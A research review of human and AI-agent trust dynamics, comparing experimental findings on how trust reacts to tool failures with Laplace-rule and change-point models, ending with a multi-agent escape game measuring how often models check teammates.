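This research starts with John Lee and Neville Moray's *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992). As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the study, volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days and could leave its two pumps and heater on automatic. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials. Trust rose slightly while the plant worked and fell sharply when a pump failed, on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray modelled each rating as a function of the previous rating, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

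Yang and colleagues studied how trust changes when failures are common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested them 40 times on which of two pictures they had seen. Each time, people chose a picture, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, chose again, and learned whether their final answer was correct. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 after a wrong one. In matched comparisons, the drops were larger than the rises by about 0.6 standard deviations.

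In this experiment, trust fell about three times as far after a failure as it rose after a success. Laplace's rule has the same asymmetry. If the current estimate is m, a failure moves it m/(1 − m) times as far as a success would. At 0.80 that is four times as far, so by this standard the falls were not an overreaction to failure. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time produces four rises in trust for every fall, so trust stays level only if each fall is four times as large as each rise.

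A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if the person gave up a correct answer because of it, but by only 3.7 if the person ignored it. This difference is hard to defend, because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. A delegator who catches an agent's errors before they do harm may therefore trust the agent more than its record warrants.

The order of failures also matters. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) analysed trust ratings from 138 people who watched a simulated self-driving car cross ten junctions. In one version, the car braked late and hard at the sixth and tenth junctions. The first fault lowered trust more than the second, and trust recovered more slowly between the faults than it had grown before them.

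Laplace's rule also produces this pattern. After five good junctions the estimate is 0.86, and a fault lowers it to 0.75. Three more good junctions raise it only to 0.82, and a second fault returns it to 0.75. Each result moves the estimate less as evidence accumulates, so a slow recovery alone isn't evidence of a grudge.

### Separate weights for success and failure

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a version of the Beta rule to individual people, in which a success adds wˢ instead of 1 to the total of good outcomes and a failure adds wᶠ instead of 1 to the total of bad ones. If the tool's reliability is a constant r, trust eventually settles at

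r wˢ ÷ (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ).

With equal weights, this is r. With unequal weights, the odds the person assigns to success are the true odds multiplied by wˢ/wᶠ. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with weights of 20 for success and 50 for failure, which would make trust in a tool with reliability 0.90 settle at 0.78. A delegator with those weights and a trust threshold of 0.90 would in the long run reject any tool with reliability below about 0.96.

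In a test of the model, 39 people each worked with simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after every trial. The model received the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. For most people, failures had more weight than successes. The model didn't fit some people, because their trust swung widely or stayed low whatever the drones did. If someone's trust is always low, their ratings can't drop to show that a tool has got worse.

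The model assumes constant reliability and gives old results as much weight as new ones, but weighting failures heavily partly makes up for this. After the invoice agent's reliability drops to 0.80, a delegator who counts failures 2.5 times as much as successes needs about 22 invoices, instead of more than 120, before her estimate falls below 0.90. However, she would also reject an agent that was consistently right 95 per cent of the time.

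### Slow decline

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tested a decline in reliability directly. They asked people online whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, split 51 to 49. An automated aid then gave its answer, and people could change theirs, but they never learned which answers were correct. For 40 participants the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent in steps of ten points over 300 trials, and for another 40 it rose from 50 to 100 per cent.

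Stated trust didn't change significantly in either group, but people in the declining group became slightly less likely to switch to the aid's answer when it disagreed with them, by about three percentage points per step. That slope was borderline statistically significant, although the two groups clearly differed from each other. By the end the aid was no better than chance, so anyone who could do better should have ignored it. Instead, the group's final accuracy fell along with the aid's.

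People did have one clue, which was that the aid agreed with their own answers less often as it got worse. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without help would agree with the aid on 70 per cent of trials at the start and 50 per cent at the end. This drop may explain why behaviour shifted, but it is a weak clue, and people who aren't sure of their own answers could easily miss it.

Feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which people got immediate feedback on their performance with the aid. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow later changes, and it fell in both groups. People may lose trust through boredom or tiredness over a long run of similar trials, so a fall in their ratings doesn't prove they noticed the aid getting worse.

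Other experiments suggest that people can notice a decline. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants rated how much a system had changed over several rounds. Those who saw falling accuracy gave ratings about 0.5 standard deviations lower than those who saw constant accuracy. Rising accuracy made a larger difference, about 1.4 standard deviations. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), 28 participants with experience in the subject used a system that was right early and wrong later, and 21 of them said their trust had started high and fallen. But five participants whose system had become more accurate also reported falling trust.

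A sudden drop in a tool's reliability can also hurt people's performance before they adapt. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from chess players whose AI advice abruptly got worse. Their performance fell sharply, then partly recovered within the next ten trials.

None of these experiments compared a sudden decline with a gradual one of the same size in the same task, so there is little evidence that people miss gradual decline. How hard it is to judge individual answers may matter more than how fast the tool gets worse.

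### Flawed answers from a chatbot

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, studied a more realistic task. People used a chatbot for work on hiring, finance or law, and a hidden researcher sometimes made its answers worse. Software scored the user's trust based on several ratings and whether the user accepted each answer. It separately scored the chatbot's trustworthiness based on the researcher's judgement.

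In 15 sessions with 144 steps, the trust score didn't change after 16 of the 25 deliberate degradations, although the screen showed the machine's score. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. An on-screen warning alone also left the score unchanged in 21 of the 26 steps where the software judged that the user trusted the machine too much. Trust fell after three of nine corrections, perhaps because the correction revealed a flaw that the user had missed.

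These figures don't show that people overlook 64 per cent of flaws. Even if the 25 events were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 45 to 80 per cent, and the events came from only 15 people. The score may also have been insensitive, because about 85 per cent of its weight came from whether the user accepted or rejected an answer. It would hardly have changed if a user became doubtful but still accepted the answer. Ding and colleagues say the results describe their system and not its users.

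### A game of trust between AI agents

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much an agent would give up to check its teammates. Four agents have to escape a room with a four-part password. Each has an arithmetic puzzle that gives one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

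- pass;
- pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently;
- volunteer a password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, but a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If no agent volunteers a password, one dies at random. An agent that escapes scores one point for each coin it has left.

Three of the agents ran on the model being tested. The fourth, D, followed a script that set which games it got wrong. The agents kept a summary of earlier games, and in most conditions they played 11 games in a row. To separate trust from a model's natural caution, Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games. A model that checks less with memory than without it has learned to trust. Chen did ten runs for each pattern of failures, five runs with a reliable D, and at least 50 separate games per model without memory.

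| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable D | After one failure by D in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models cut their checking by about 60 to 85 per cent when D was reliable. GPT-5.4-mini cut it by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly cut it at all.

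The cut in checking mostly reflects trust in the whole team, though Chen interprets it as trust in D. Agents tended to check the early puzzles first, and D always had the last one. GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer checks per game, and only about 0.14 of those would have been on D. The rest would have been on copies of GPT-5.1, which were presumably reliable too.

Most models continued to check more after a failure in the first game, but Sonnet did not. GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7 to 48 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its share from 3 to 28 per cent. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks across the team.

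When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, both more than with a reliable D. Checking fell again as D played well, but more slowly than with a partner that had never failed. Laplace's rule also gives a slower rise in trust after a failure. A partner with no failures reaches an estimated reliability of 0.90 after eight successes, while one that failed once at the start needs 17.

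### Do failures close together deserve more suspicion?

Chen also varied the timing of the failures while keeping their number at two. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at D, compared with 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The timing affected whom the agents checked but hardly changed the total number of checks.

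Part of the gap for Opus comes from averaging, because the figure for separated failures includes games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once. If Opus behaved in those games as it did after a single early failure, its share after the second failure was about 43 per cent, which removes more than a third of the gap. The same correction barely changes the gap for Sonnet.

Chen argues that the agents can't simply have been counting evidence, because the separated failures were equally numerous and the second was more recent. One way to test this is to calculate the probability that D's next answer will be right, given all of its results, using two simple methods. One is Laplace's rule, and the other is the change-point method described earlier, with a one-in-ten chance of a change after each game. The table gives the forecasts from both.

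| Time of forecast | Counting: failures in games 1 and 2 | Counting: failures in games 1 and 5 | Change-point: failures in games 1 and 2 | Change-point: failures in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the second failure | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| After game 6 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| After game 11 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Both reasoners react more strongly at first to adjacent failures, so a strong first reaction need not be a bias. But this doesn't explain lasting suspicion, because by game 6 the counting reasoner trusts the two partners equally, and the change-point reasoner trusts the one with adjacent failures more, since the bad period seems to be over.

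Lasting suspicion could still be reasonable, because the agents didn't see D's results and had to infer failures from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. One wrong password could be any teammate's fault, but a second in the next game gives suspicious agents a chance to trace the problem to D. Although Chen kept the number of failures the same, the agents may not have detected the same number.

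Adjacent failures also suggest that D's errors persist. Suppose D either makes isolated errors in one game out of ten or has bad spells. A spell begins with probability 0.1 after a good game and ends with probability 0.4 after a bad one. If the chance that D starts in a spell equals the long-run share of games spent in spells, the adjacent failures favour spells by about five to one, and the separated ones favour isolated errors by about five to two. After a good game, the risk of an error in the next one is 10 per cent under both models. But an agent learns more from finding an error if the error is likely to continue, so checking D can be more useful even when the forecast is the same.

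Chen suggests another cause, that the agents' running summaries turn two adjacent failures into a simple story that D is unreliable. An experimenter could test this by giving the agents a plain list of D's results instead. If adjacent failures still caused longer suspicion, missing evidence couldn't be the reason.

The models also responded differently to early and late failures. In the last three games, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used more of their checks on D if it had failed in games 4 and 5 than if it had failed in games 1 and 2. Using a forgetting factor would lead to the same behavior, because it gives more weight to recent failures. Opus did the opposite, as if the early failures had a more lasting effect. These differences are tentative because there were only ten runs of each kind.

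### When should a failure count for more?

The delegation threshold already accounts for the harm an error would do, so a delegator who also multiplies each failure by 2.5 in her reliability estimate for that reason counts the harm twice. Extra weight is more justified if she misses many errors. If she notices only two in five and counts the rest as successes, a weight of 2.5 brings her estimate roughly back to the true reliability. Extra weight is also reasonable when a failure may be the first sign of a lasting change or of dishonesty.

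A user can also abandon a sound tool because of early bad luck. Suppose she drops any agent that makes two errors in its first ten tasks. An agent with a reliability of 0.95 has about a 9 per cent chance of being dropped. She then gets no more results from it and can't discover her mistake, whereas if she wrongly keeps a bad agent, she can still learn from its later errors. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes this kind of biased sampling as self-fulfilling.

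Even a temporary loss of trust can hurt performance. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that after an AI system misled people, they trusted it less on the next task and performed worse. This was an exploratory analysis, so the link may not be causal. In data on judgements about art, Liu found that the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right.

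The escape game shows a similar drawback. Across the runs in which D sometimes failed, wrong passwords killed GPT-5.1's agents about 5 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash's less than 1 per cent. But about 11 per cent of the time with GPT-5.1 and 56 per cent with Flash, agents died because nobody volunteered. These figures depend on the rules of the game, which penalise hesitation. In work where a delay does little harm and an error does a lot, Flash's caution might be the better policy.

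A delegator who stops relying on a tool can limit the loss by still giving it a few low-stakes tasks with known answers. If it does well on them, she has evidence for using it again.
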